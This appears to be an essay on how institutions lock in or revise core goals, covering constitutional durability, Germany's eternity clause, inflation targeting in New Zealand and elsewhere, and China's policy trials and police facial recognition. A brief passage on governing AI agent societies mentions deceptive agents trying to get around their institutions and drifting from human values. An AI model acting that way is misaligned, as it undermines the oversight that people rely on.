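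*Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, a blog post by one of the book's authors, describes how the risk changes with age. It peaks at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age fifteen and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. (These figures don't quite fit the nineteen-year lifespan. If the yearly risk never exceeded 27 in 1,000, about 59 percent of constitutions would survive to nineteen.)

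Elkins and colleagues explain why constitutions end by considering a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. The leader can obey it, amend or reinterpret it, or set it aside. A war gives the leader more to lose by obeying. Setting the constitution aside is riskier if courts and rivals are likely to resist, and the leader has less reason to try if amendment is easy. The data broadly fit this account. Wars and other crises shortened the time constitutions lasted, while a flexible amendment procedure and a legitimate process of adoption lengthened it, and some design features could add decades.

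The United States seems to be an exception. Its constitution has lasted since 1789, though *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts 27 successes in roughly 12,000 attempts to amend it, or about 0.2 percent. Elkins and colleagues observe that Supreme Court judges have adapted the document to modern life through interpretation, so it may be more flexible than its amendment rule suggests. Later research has also questioned whether formal rules show how hard a constitution is to amend, because political habits matter too. The link between easy amendment and survival is plausible, but countries that choose flexible rules may differ from others in ways that also help their constitutions last.

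A constitution's age is also a poor measure of lock-in, because a country's constitution and its form of government can change independently. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy after significant amendments. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, but according to Elkins and colleagues, its government remained authoritarian throughout.

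### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 rules out any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal system. It also protects the division of the country into states and their participation in lawmaking. The drafters had reason for caution, because in 1933 the German parliament had given Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself. That vote reached the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments after the Communist deputies had been arrested or driven into hiding.

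In Luhmann's terms, Article 79(3) divides the programs into some that parliament may change and some that it may not.

| What might change | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary statute, such as a water law | A simple majority, in most cases |
| Most articles of the Basic Law | Two-thirds of both chambers |
| The principles that Article 79(3) protects | Nobody, by amendment |
| The code of legal and illegal | Nobody, if the system is still to count as law |

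Germans have another route under Article 146, which provides that the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution they have freely adopted takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether that new constitution could abandon the protected principles. Judges also have to decide what dignity requires in each new case, so its meaning can change without any change to the text.

Such a clause is meant to prevent a few outcomes permanently. The best argument for it is that a majority that abolishes elections also stops later majorities from correcting the mistake. The protected principles are broad, and parliament can amend almost everything else, which should relieve some of the pressure that brings down rigid constitutions. But the clause only lets judges declare a forbidden amendment void. If the army and the police ignored the judges, it would fail along with the rest of the constitution.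 This weakness would matter much less if machines interpreted and enforced the text.

### Parsons and a society of AI agents

To make a clause unamendable is to assume that a society has some values it must not lose. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who taught Luhmann, held a general version of this view. He argued that every society must do four things: obtain resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together, and maintain its shared values and pass them on. He called the last of these pattern maintenance, or latency.

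Luhmann thought that modern societies had managed without agreement on shared values. They had promised happiness and then solidarity, he wrote, and achieved neither in the twentieth century, yet their courts and markets kept operating. He invited sociologists to study complexity instead of taking homeostasis as their guiding idea. Chile in 1973 suggests that Parsons had a point, since a country can become so divided over its aims that its institutions break down. But people in stable democracies disagree about a great deal, so the shared values may need to cover little more than how to settle disputes.

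*Governance by Design* (Ruan, preprint, April 2026) applies Parsons's theory to societies of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own, find each other online and trade services without a central organizer. Ruan uses a thermostat to explain Parsons's hierarchy. The temperature setting represents values, the controller represents government, and the furnace represents the economy. The setting uses hardly any energy but directs the furnace, which uses the most. Ruan prefers Parsons to Luhmann partly because he thinks Luhmann's theory lacks the structure needed to hold agents accountable to the people they act for.

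Ruan divides each of Parsons's four functions into four, which gives 16 institutions that an agent society should develop. For each institution, he asks whether it has the necessary infrastructure, operates, coordinates with the others, and rests on written values. He applied the resulting 64 tests to the projects and services around OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. Only 12 of the tests (19 percent) found anything, and only one of those 12 concerned the four institutions for maintaining values. None of the 16 institutions coordinated with another or rested on written values.

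Two researchers scored the tests independently and mostly agreed, and a more generous reading raised the total only to 19. But their agreement shows that they applied the checklist consistently, not that it is the right one. Baxter's complaint about Parsons applies here, since anyone can keep dividing each function into four more. Ruan notes that another round would produce 256 questions. He calls the scheme an organizing device rather than a testable theory, and concedes that deceptive agents would try to get around its institutions. He also makes the stronger claim that all 16 are necessary, and says that evidence against it would include an agent society that stayed cooperative and aligned with human values with fewer than eight.

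Ruan's highest institution has to preserve core human values, watch for drift away from them, and make it possible to revise them. He keeps it separate from the agents' constitution, which would contain the rules of government and the procedure for amending them. Allowing revision makes the proposal more open than one that fixes today's values permanently. But drift and revision can look identical from the outside, because in both cases the agents start to act on different values. One way to tell them apart is to count a change as revision only if it came through what Finnveden and colleagues call an endorsed source of change, such as a vote.

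## Inflation targeting by central banks

A country's inflation target is a published number, so anyone can see when it changes and who changed it. An elected government or a statute sets the target, usually a 2 percent annual rise in prices, and the central bank adjusts a short-term interest rate to meet it. If inflation is too high, the bank raises the rate, so loans cost more, people spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. If inflation is too low, the bank cuts the rate. Because a rate change takes a year or more to have its full effect, the bank relies on forecasts and publishes reports explaining its decisions and any missed targets.

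Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. Goal independence lets a bank choose the aims of monetary policy, such as putting steady output ahead of steady prices, while instrument independence lets it choose how to pursue its aims. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its goal came from an agreement with the government. The US Federal Reserve had a good deal of both, because Congress had given it a vague mandate. A bank required to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither.

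The drought country could divide authority in the same way, by letting an AI set the water ration while parliament sets the household guarantee.

### Why governments tie their own hands

Suppose unions and employers agree on wages in January, expecting 2 percent inflation. If the government cuts interest rates in June, prices rise faster than wages, so labor becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. The government gains from the surprise, but the unions will expect higher inflation when they negotiate next January.

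A simple version of the standard model shows the trap. Let *π* be inflation and *πᵉ* the inflation people expect. The policymaker wants to minimize a loss

*L* = ½(*π* − 2)² − *b*(*π* − *πᵉ*)

where the first term is the cost of missing 2 percent and the second is the gain from surprising people. For any given expectation, the loss is smallest at *π* = 2 + *b*. With *b* = 3, that is 5 percent.

| People expect | Policymaker delivers | Loss |
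|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2 percent | 0 |
| 2 percent | 5 percent | −4.5 |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 4.5 |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 9 |

A policymaker who has promised 2 percent inflation can gain by surprising people with 5. People who understand this expect 5 percent from the start, so the policymaker gets the higher inflation without the benefit of surprise. Keeping the promise is then the worst choice, because wages have already risen in expectation of 5 percent and firms would lay people off. Everyone would be better off if the policymaker had been unable to choose 5 percent. Economists call this time inconsistency, because a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general argument in 1977.

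Debelle and Fischer point out that economists first used this argument to support a fixed rule, which a technical office could apply without independence. But a fixed rule works badly when shocks hit the economy. Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, although such a person would do too little about recessions. Carl Walsh proposed a contract that cuts the governor's pay as inflation rises. Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank should be given a clear goal from outside, be free to choose how to pursue it, and be accountable for the results.

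The evidence for central bank independence was thin. Across 17 industrialized countries, inflation tended to be lower where the law gave the bank a price-stability goal and where the bank controlled interest rates, while the way governments appointed governors made no clear difference. But this may be because a public that hates inflation both creates such banks and supports the measures that keep inflation low. Independence also had an economic cost. In the early 1980s, each percentage point of disinflation cost Germany, whose central bank was famously independent, about 3.6 percent of GDP, compared with 1.8 percent in the United States.

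### Changing the rate and changing the target

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that matched the Federal Reserve's recent decisions fairly well:

*i* = 2 + *π* + 0.5(*π* − *π**) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the interest rate, *π* is inflation, *π** is the target, and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. The 2 at the start is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy.

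At 6 percent inflation with no output gap, a 2 percent target gives an interest rate of 2 + 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 10 percent. A 4 percent target gives 2 + 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 percent.

| Inflation | Rate with a 2 percent target | Rate with a 4 percent target |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 4 percent | 7 percent | 6 percent |
| 2 percent | 4 percent | 3 percent |

When a bank with a 2 percent target cuts its rate from 10 to 7 percent because inflation has fallen to 4, it is still trying to bring inflation down to 2. Its rate is 3 points above inflation, which is high enough to keep slowing the economy. A bank with a 4 percent target would set its rate at 6 percent, only 2 points above inflation, which is neutral, so inflation would stay at 4. Raising the target therefore lowers the interest rate by 1 point at first, but the rate eventually settles at 6 percent instead of 4. A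 borrower who welcomed the change would end up paying a higher rate, though inflation would also erode the debt faster.

An outsider who sees only the interest rate cannot always tell whether a central bank has changed its inflation target or is responding to a weak economy. At 6 percent inflation, a 9 percent rate fits a 4 percent target, but it also fits a 2 percent target in an economy producing 2 percent less than it could. A bank might quietly give up on its target while claiming to worry about a recession. Publishing the target and the forecasts makes that harder to hide.

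No central bank follows the formula mechanically. In June 2022, US inflation was about 7 percent by the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. Assuming no output gap, the formula gives an interest rate of 11.5 percent, but the Fed's actual rate peaked at about 5.5 percent a year later.

### New Zealand's changing target

New Zealand was the first country to adopt an inflation target. According to McDermott and Williams, its inflation had been around 10 to 15 percent since the early 1970s. The Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the bank's main objective. It required the finance minister and the governor to agree on a published target, and let the minister dismiss a governor who pursued that target inadequately. The government could replace the objective for up to 12 months at a time, but only by a public order.

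The first policy targets agreement, printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), defined price stability as inflation between 0 and 2 percent and gave the Reserve Bank of New Zealand until December 1992 to reach it. The bank's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement* records the later changes.

| Year | Change | Who wanted it, and the main reason |
|---|---|---|
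| 1996 | Range becomes 0 to 3 percent | The National and New Zealand First parties, in a coalition deal |
| 2002 | Range becomes 1 to 3 percent, over the medium term | A Labour-led government, to give the bank more flexibility |
| 2012 | Focus on the 2 percent midpoint | A National-led government and a new governor, to steady expectations |
| 2018 | Support for employment added | A Labour-led government, to give jobs formal weight |
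| 2021 | Bank must assess its effect on house prices | A Labour government, because house prices were soaring |
| June 2023 | House prices moved from the objectives to a reporting duty | A Labour government, after the bank's own review |
| December 2023 | Employment objective removed | A National-led government, which blamed it for high inflation |

The bank presents the first two changes as technical improvements. Michael Reddell, one of the governor's three direct subordinates in 2002, gives a more political account in Croaking Cassandra's *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (2016). He writes that the bank accepted the 1996 change but had not asked for it. In April 2002 the governor, Don Brash, resigned to run for parliament with the opposition, which infuriated the prime minister, Helen Clark. Her government also feared that rising interest rates would hurt exporters. Clark favored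 Australia's target, which centered on 2.5 percent. The new governor, Alan Bollard, resisted, and his staff advised that 2.5 percent was too high to count as price stability under the Act. The two sides agreed to drop the part of the range between 0 and 1 percent, where underlying inflation had never been.

Surveys showed no immediate rise in expected inflation. Reddell thinks this was because few people had taken the bottom of the range seriously. Bollard soon cut interest rates by 0.75 percentage points, which he later conceded was unnecessary, and underlying inflation rose above 3 percent over the next few years. In Reddell's view, the old target would have made that mistake a little harder to make.

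These changes came through elections, coalition deals and published agreements, so they are good examples of what Finnveden and colleagues call endorsed sources of change. In over thirty years, they moved the midpoint only from 1 percent to 2 percent. Governments changed the secondary objectives much more freely, and in May 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, advised them to make changes less often. *RBNZ’s frequent remit adjustments risk policy error, OECD warns* (The Business Times, 2026) reports the OECD's argument that frequent changes make policy less predictable and raise the risk of mistakes.

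Labour campaigned in 2026 on restoring the employment objective. Its leader called this mainstream, while analysts at Westpac bank thought it might slightly slow inflation's return to target, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Election race stokes investor fears on policy backflips*. The November election left the matter open. *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026) reports that the governing coalition fell one seat short of a majority and began talks with a fourth party. New Zealand First can bargain over the target, as it could in 1996, but accounts of its position conflict. The Otago Daily Times lists a single mandate among the party's proposals, while interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'* (2026) reports that the party's leader favors restoring the employment objective.

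### Reviews in Canada, Britain, the United States and the euro area

Other countries revisit their targets on different schedules, and none of the four has moved far from 2 percent.

| Place | Who sets the number | How often they revisit it | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Government and central bank together | Every five years | 2 percent through 2031 |
| Britain | The chancellor, who is the finance minister | Every year | 2 percent, confirmed in 2025 |
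| United States | The Federal Reserve, under a broad statute | About every five years | 2 percent, kept in 2025 |
| Euro area | The European Central Bank, under a treaty | Next due in 2030 | 2 percent, kept in 2025 |

On November 5, 2026, the Canadian government and the Bank of Canada renewed the bank's inflation target, keeping 2 percent as the center of a range from 1 to 3 percent (Lord, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*, 2026). Their 2021 agreement had also let the bank overshoot the target moderately to support employment (The Star, *Bank of Canada renews 2% inflation target*, 2021). The new agreement drops the overshoot wording and references to climate change, according to Head Topics' *Bank of Canada Adjusts Inflation Metrics to Support 2 Per Cent Target*, a less reliable source. Lord notes that the bank can still support a healthy labor market when shocks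 hit, so the practical difference may be small.

Britain's chancellor can change the inflation target every year. In December 2003 Gordon Brown replaced a 2.5 percent target with a 2 percent one, but he also switched to a price index that usually rises more slowly, so the lower number did not mean tighter policy. When inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England has to write the chancellor an open letter explaining the miss and what the bank will do about it, but the letter doesn't change the target.

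The American and European central banks have more freedom to define their goals. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and in 2012 the Federal Reserve defined stable prices as 2 percent inflation. In its 2020 review, after years of inflation below that target, it promised to aim moderately above 2 percent for a while to make up the shortfall. Inflation then rose sharply for other reasons, and the Federal Reserve dropped the promise in its 2025 review. In its 2021 review, the European Central Bank replaced its target of "below, but close to, 2 percent" with exactly 2 percent, and treated misses in either direction as equally undesirable. In its 2025 review, it kept that target and called for forceful or persistent action against large, lasting misses on either side.

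These reviews mostly changed how the banks respond when inflation misses the target. In Argyris and Schön's terms, that is closer to single-loop than to double-loop learning, although the European Central Bank's 2021 review did adjust the target slightly.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

As economies reopened after the COVID-19 lockdowns, demand recovered faster than factories and shipping could. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then pushed up energy and food prices. Inflation rose far above target in all five places.

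| Place | Peak inflation | Policy rate, lowest to highest | Inflation in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 7.3 percent | 0.25 to 5.5 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Canada | 8.1 percent | 0.25 to 5 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Britain | 11.1 percent | 0.1 to 5.25 percent | 1.7 percent |
| United States | 9.1 percent | About 0.1 to 5.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Euro area | 10.6 percent | −0.5 to 4 percent | 1.7 percent |

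(All the peaks came in 2022, and New Zealand's figures are for a quarter of the year.)

The central banks reacted late. Most at first treated the rise in prices as temporary, and Head Topics reports that the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, has since admitted that his bank was too slow to see how long it would last. They were cautious because a higher interest rate restrains output as well as prices. This helps when a surge in spending has pushed both up, but when a war cuts off supplies, prices rise while output falls, and a higher rate makes the fall in output worse. A central bank with one main instrument cannot correct both problems at once, which is a small example of Ashby's law of requisite variety.

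Inflation then fell faster than many economists had expected, without the deep recessions they had feared. Supporters of the banks credit them with this, but supply chains recovered and energy prices fell at the same time. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that shortages and commodity prices had caused most of the early surge in the United States, while the tight labor market was becoming more important. Japan's central bank kept its main rate at −0.1 percent until March 2024, yet inflation fell from 4.3 percent in January 2023 to about 2 percent a year later. This suggests that some of the decline elsewhere would have happened without higher interest rates. But Japan's surge was much smaller, its government subsidized energy bills, and its prices had been nearly flat for decades.

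The banks' best argument is that people kept believing in the target. If workers had expected 8 percent inflation to last, they would have demanded raises to match, and firms would have raised prices to pay for them. Surveys mostly showed that people expected high inflation for a year or two, then something much closer to 2 percent. Besides directly affecting spending, higher interest rates probably helped sustain this belief, but nobody can reliably measure how much.

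War in the Middle East raised fuel prices in 2026. New Zealand's central bank forecast inflation of 4.2 percent for the second quarter, and Canadian inflation reached 3.1 percent in September. The Bank of Canada raised its policy rate to 2.5 percent the next month. According to Libnanews' *Canada*, the bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, now wants to respond sooner to supply shocks that threaten to last, while still ignoring brief ones.

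### Whether the target should be higher

The main argument for a higher target is that it gives a central bank more room to cut its rate in a recession. The bank can't cut much below zero, because people would withdraw their money and hold cash. If the neutral rate is 1 percent after inflation, the normal rate is 3 percent with a 2 percent target and 5 percent with a 4 percent target. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by more than 5 percentage points both after 2000 and after 2007, so 3 points might not be enough. Blanchard and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund raised the possibility of a 4 percent target in 2010, and Blanchard argued for 3 percent in 2022.

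Higher inflation has costs even when everyone expects it. Michael Reddell's blog, Croaking Cassandra, mentions the tax on savings. Suppose a savings account always pays 2 points more than inflation and the saver pays 30 percent tax on the interest. With 2 percent inflation, the account pays 4 percent and the saver keeps 2.8 percent, a real gain of 0.8 points. With 4 percent inflation, it pays 6 percent and the saver keeps 4.2 percent, a real gain of only 0.2 points. Rather than raise inflation, Reddell would make cash less of an obstacle to negative interest rates, which would give central banks the same room to cut.

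A more serious objection is that people may stop believing in a target that officials revise during a miss. Suppose the inflation people expect is a weighted average of the target and current inflation. Inflation is 6 percent, the target is 2 percent, and people give the target a weight of 0.8. They then expect

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 percent

If the government raises the target to 4 percent and people trust it as much as before, they expect inflation of 4.4 percent. But they may reason that officials who moved the target once will move it again. If the weight they give the target drops to 0.4, they expect 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 percent. The higher target raises expected inflation by 1.6 points, and the loss of trust raises it by another 0.8. Bringing inflation down to 4 percent might now require a recession.

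This fear is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. New Zealand raised its target twice without an obvious loss of trust, though both changes were small and neither came during a crisis. A central bank can also lose trust by keeping a target and missing it for years. Still, a failed experiment could do a lot of damage, and Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015) notes that keeping inflation low requires a commitment that will sometimes be highly unpopular. A government has not made that commitment if it can abandon the target whenever the target is unpopular.

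### Why reviews keep choosing 2 percent

The usual 2 percent target has no deep justification. In 1988, before New Zealand had a formal target, its finance minister, Roger Douglas, said in a television interview that he wanted inflation of around 0 to 1 percent, and officials used that as their starting point. Other countries adopted similar figures. Economists could defend a small positive number, because price indexes tend to overstate inflation slightly and falling prices are dangerous, but the same reasoning could have justified 1.5 or 3 percent.

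Once people had built 2 percent inflation into wages, mortgages and pensions, keeping the target became valuable for its own sake. Each year of stable expectations gives central banks another reason to leave it alone at the next review. This resembles what MacAskill calls path-dependence. Keeping the target could still be sensible, just as a country has good reason to keep driving on the side of the road it happened to choose.

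It is also hard to find a good time to change the target. If inflation is below target, people may doubt that a bank that can't reach 2 percent could reach 4, as Reddell argued in 2016. If inflation is above target, raising the target looks like giving up on the current one. When inflation is close to target, few people see a problem to solve. A government could avoid this by deciding in a calm year that a new target will take effect several years later, but voters are least likely to ask for a new target in calm years.

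The people who run a review also decide what it may question. The Federal Reserve announced before its 2025 review that the 2 percent goal would not be part of it. Macklem likewise said ahead of Canada's review that the target would not change, according to Advisor.ca's *Bank of Canada inflation target won't change in 2026 mandate review*. There was a case for excluding the question, because an open debate could have unsettled expectations. But the same argument can be made before every future review, however strong the arguments for a different target become. Canada studied a higher target before its 2016 renewal and rejected it, which shows that a bank can examine the question without causing a panic.

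The public would probably not have chosen a higher target in 2026 anyway. CityNews' *Public support is strong for two per cent inflation target* (2026) reports that Canadians who took part in the bank's consultation did not want prices to rise further, though they disliked higher interest rates too. Many said the official price index did not match what they paid in shops, so they trusted the bank less. They objected to how inflation is measured, a complaint the bank can partly address by explaining the index better, and to the cost of living, which stays high after inflation returns to 2 percent because prices don't fall back.

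## Policy experiments under one-party rule in China

The Chinese Communist Party publishes its aims, as a central bank publishes its inflation target, but those aims have changed so much since it took power in 1949 that it is hard to say which of them it holds fixed. The Party collectivized farms and later broke up the collectives. It took over private firms and later invited business owners to become members. Throughout these changes, it has never let another party compete with it for power.

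### Four principles and a new task

Mao Zedong, who led the Party until he died in 1976, had made class struggle its priority. In December 1978 its leaders chose economic modernization instead. Three months later Deng Xiaoping (1979), in *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles*, told a Party conference that modernization depended on four commitments:

- keeping to the socialist road
- upholding the dictatorship of the proletariat
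- upholding the leadership of the Communist Party
- upholding Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought

Deng, by then the Party's dominant figure, was willing to change much else. In the same speech he called for lowering unrealistic production targets, reorganizing or closing unprofitable state enterprises, and learning from foreign technology. Over the next few years, peasants began to farm their own plots under contract, and the government opened four special economic zones to foreign investors, including Shenzhen. In a February 1984 talk, printed in *Deng Xiaoping Selected Works*, he proposed opening more cities, and the government opened 14 that year.

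People could argue about farm contracts, but the Four Basic Principles were closed to debate, according to the 8964 Museum, an online museum about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The authorities soon banned the Democracy Walls, where people had put up posters demanding political change. *Four Basic Principles (1979)*, a page on Chinese propaganda posters, says the principles gave the Party something to fall back on if reform went in a direction it did not want.

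### From point to surface

The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described how the Party found its new policies, a method he called "experimentation under hierarchy". Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, attributes China's adaptability to wide experimentation combined with long-term priorities. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, set out the usual steps:

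1. A central ministry publishes guidelines for a trial, sometimes after a local government has tried the idea on its own.
2. The central government picks provinces, which then choose cities or counties. In about 40 percent of trials, local governments can volunteer.
3. Each site writes its own plan for carrying out the policy.
4. If the results look good, the ministry may add more sites, hold some up as models and finally issue a national policy.
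5. If the results look bad, the trial quietly stops spreading. The government rarely cancels one openly.

Chinese officials call this kind of policy experiment "from point to surface". It began with land reform in the 1940s, when the Communists had too few administrators to reform every region at once. Ashby's homeostat could try only one combination of settings at a time, and a bad one upset the whole machine. But a country with hundreds of cities can try many policies at once and confine most of the damage to the places that try them.

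Carbon trading went through all the steps. It requires companies to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, and those that cut their emissions can sell spare permits. In 2011 the central government chose Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Chongqing, Shenzhen and the provinces of Guangdong and Hubei as trial sites. After this single wave of trials, it adopted the policy nationally in 2021. But Wang and Yang point out that the sites were among the most developed places in China. A trial in Shanghai is a poor guide to whether a remote county has enough inspectors to check its factories' emissions.

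### How the choice of sites biased the results

Wang and Yang found that this was typical. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 trials, run by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 54 percent of the trials led to national policies. For each trial, they compared income per person in the chosen places with that in the places left out, in the year before the trial began. The chosen places were richer in 80.7 percent of trials, whereas random selection would have given about half.

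Career incentives partly explain why trials tilted toward richer places. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22 percent more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more trials when their leaders had more to gain from one. Favoritism mattered too. When a ministry got a new minister who had once worked in a province, it assigned about 29 percent more trials there. Wang and Yang estimate that such incentives account for nearly half of the tilt.

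Local leaders also worked harder during trials. They spent about 5 percent more in the relevant part of the budget, an increase that did not appear elsewhere when the policy went national.

The two biases can add up. Suppose a policy raises growth by 3 points in rich counties and 1 point in poor ones. If the country has equal numbers of each, the true average is 2 points. If four-fifths of the trial sites are rich, the trial average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points. If extra spending at the trial sites adds another half point, the ministry measures 3.1 points. It could correct for this if it knew where the extra 1.1 points came from.

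Wang and Yang tested whether the central government made such corrections by examining trial sites that had good luck unrelated to the policy. Some counties, for example, received windfalls from land sales because of their terrain and national interest rates. If a trial county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. If a city happened to get a distinctly more ambitious leader partway through a trial, the policy became 7.1 points more likely to do so. The central government was therefore attributing some of the effects of good luck to the policies. On average, a policy's measured effect on growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites, and places that resembled the sites gained more than other places.

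Wang and Yang (2025) reached the same main conclusions in the version they published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They do not compare China with a country that runs no trials, so their results don't show that China would have done better without trials. One of their cases suggests that repeated trials can correct an early bias. A reform that gave counties more control over their budgets started in rich counties, where it helped, and spread to poorer ones, where it did harm. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out nationwide. The government ended the trial in 2015 without adopting the policy.

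The choice of able sites also has a more favorable explanation. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026), which examines a 2017 trial of insurance against farming catastrophes, notes that the central government usually sets the aim and leaves the details to the sites. Places that are good at organizing reforms may work out details that others can copy. On this view, a trial serves more to develop a policy than to measure its effects. But the commission that oversees many of the trials says it wants representative sites, and Wang and Yang found no stronger tilt toward rich places in complicated trials, where skill should matter most. This evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a county's income is only a rough measure of how well it is run.

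### Facial recognition and protest

Wang and Yang found that places with recent unrest were less likely to become trial sites, especially when the central government chose the sites. The government therefore learned less about how its policies worked in those places. Local police also responded to unrest by buying facial recognition software.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centered on a city, with itself over time. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest, or about 18 more incidents in a quarter, increased police contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter by 0.2 standard deviations, which is less than one contract. The effect was nearly twice as large when they counted only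 the unrest they could attribute to the weather.

It was harder to tell whether the software reduced later unrest, because police bought more of it in places where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, for example, so when unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, local weather helps predict whether it will break out here too. They then asked whether the same favorable weather produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. Their main estimate is

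*U* = 0.92*W* − 0.01*A* − 0.23*WA* + other factors

where *U* is unrest, *W* is how favorable the weather is to unrest and *A* is the stock of police AI, all in standard deviations from the average. With an average stock, *A* = 0, and one unit of favorable weather raises unrest by 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it raises unrest by only 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, which is a quarter less. Where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI that banks, schools and hospitals had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern cities.

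The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The police also did not buy the software at random. News reports miss many protests because China censors its press, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI, and making protest somewhat less likely falls far short of lock-in.

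They also found that within two years of a first police contract in a restive area, a software company had produced about 10 more products than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. In principle this could become a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases lead to better software, and better software makes unrest easier to suppress.

Policy trials and surveillance cameras both help the Party stay in power, but trials can expose discontent while cameras can suppress it. If a trial reveals that farmers hate a new tax, the government can drop it. But officials may never learn that the tax was a mistake if the police use cameras to deter the farmers from protesting.

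### Resilience, decay and tighter control

In 2003 the political scientist Andrew Nathan used the phrase "authoritarian resilience" to explain why the Party had survived the Tiananmen protests and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Party had changed how it governed as well as its policies. Nathan pointed to more orderly successions, promotion by merit, a clearer division of labor between institutions, and channels through which citizens could complain without challenging the regime.

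Other scholars expected the regime to decay. Minxin Pei argued in 2006 that leaders who refused to risk their power would leave reform half finished, and that corruption would grow as a result. In 2015 David Shambaugh wrote that the endgame of Communist rule had begun. The Party is still in power more than a decade later, but Nathan's account has not held up well either. He thought orderly succession helped sustain the regime, and it has mostly gone. China abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping, who had led the Party since 2012, began a third term as its leader in 2022. Orderly succession may have mattered less than Nathan thought, or its loss may hurt the regime when Xi has to be replaced.

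Local experimentation seems to have weakened under Xi. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. Over that period, about 80 percent of new policy ideas started with local governments, and nearly a quarter of those were taken up in national pilots or directives. After 2013, the share of local policies that came from the top rose by about 30 percent, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Before 2013, officials who innovated more had better promotion prospects. Afterward that advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly gained a similar one.

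Central direction led to some policies that didn't suit local conditions, such as orders to build wind farms in provinces with little wind. Luo and colleagues estimate the cost at 400 billion yuan of output a year and call it huge, though it equals only about 0.4 percent of China's GDP in 2020. They also found that the older system wasted ideas, because rival officials avoided copying each other and adoption of a policy fell by about 40 percent once the politician who created it moved on. More central control can reduce that waste, but they estimate that its costs are more than four times its benefits.

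*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* disputes that experimentation has declined. Based on two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, it argues that local governments used to choose whether to experiment but now have to because the center expects it. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' findings, since officials can run as many trials as before while trying fewer unusual ideas. Officials who have to run a trial to please a superior also have little reason to report that it failed. Neither source settles what has happened since 2020, when Luo and colleagues' data end.

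### What the Party holds fixed

Deng's four principles look like a list of core goals, but most of them have proved flexible.

| Principle | What has changed since 1979 |
|---|---|
| The socialist road | Deng described socialism as public ownership and pay according to work. The constitution has protected private property since 2004. |
| The dictatorship of the proletariat | The 1982 constitution calls it the people's democratic dictatorship. |
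| The leadership of the Communist Party | A 2018 amendment added it to the first article of the constitution. |
| Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought | The Party has added the doctrines of later leaders, including Deng and Xi. |

Party leaders kept the words "socialist road" but changed their meaning, much as German judges can reinterpret "dignity" without any change to the constitutional clause that protects it. Only the commitment to Party leadership has become firmer. This suggests that Party rule is the core goal, and that class struggle and economic growth have each been policies serving it.

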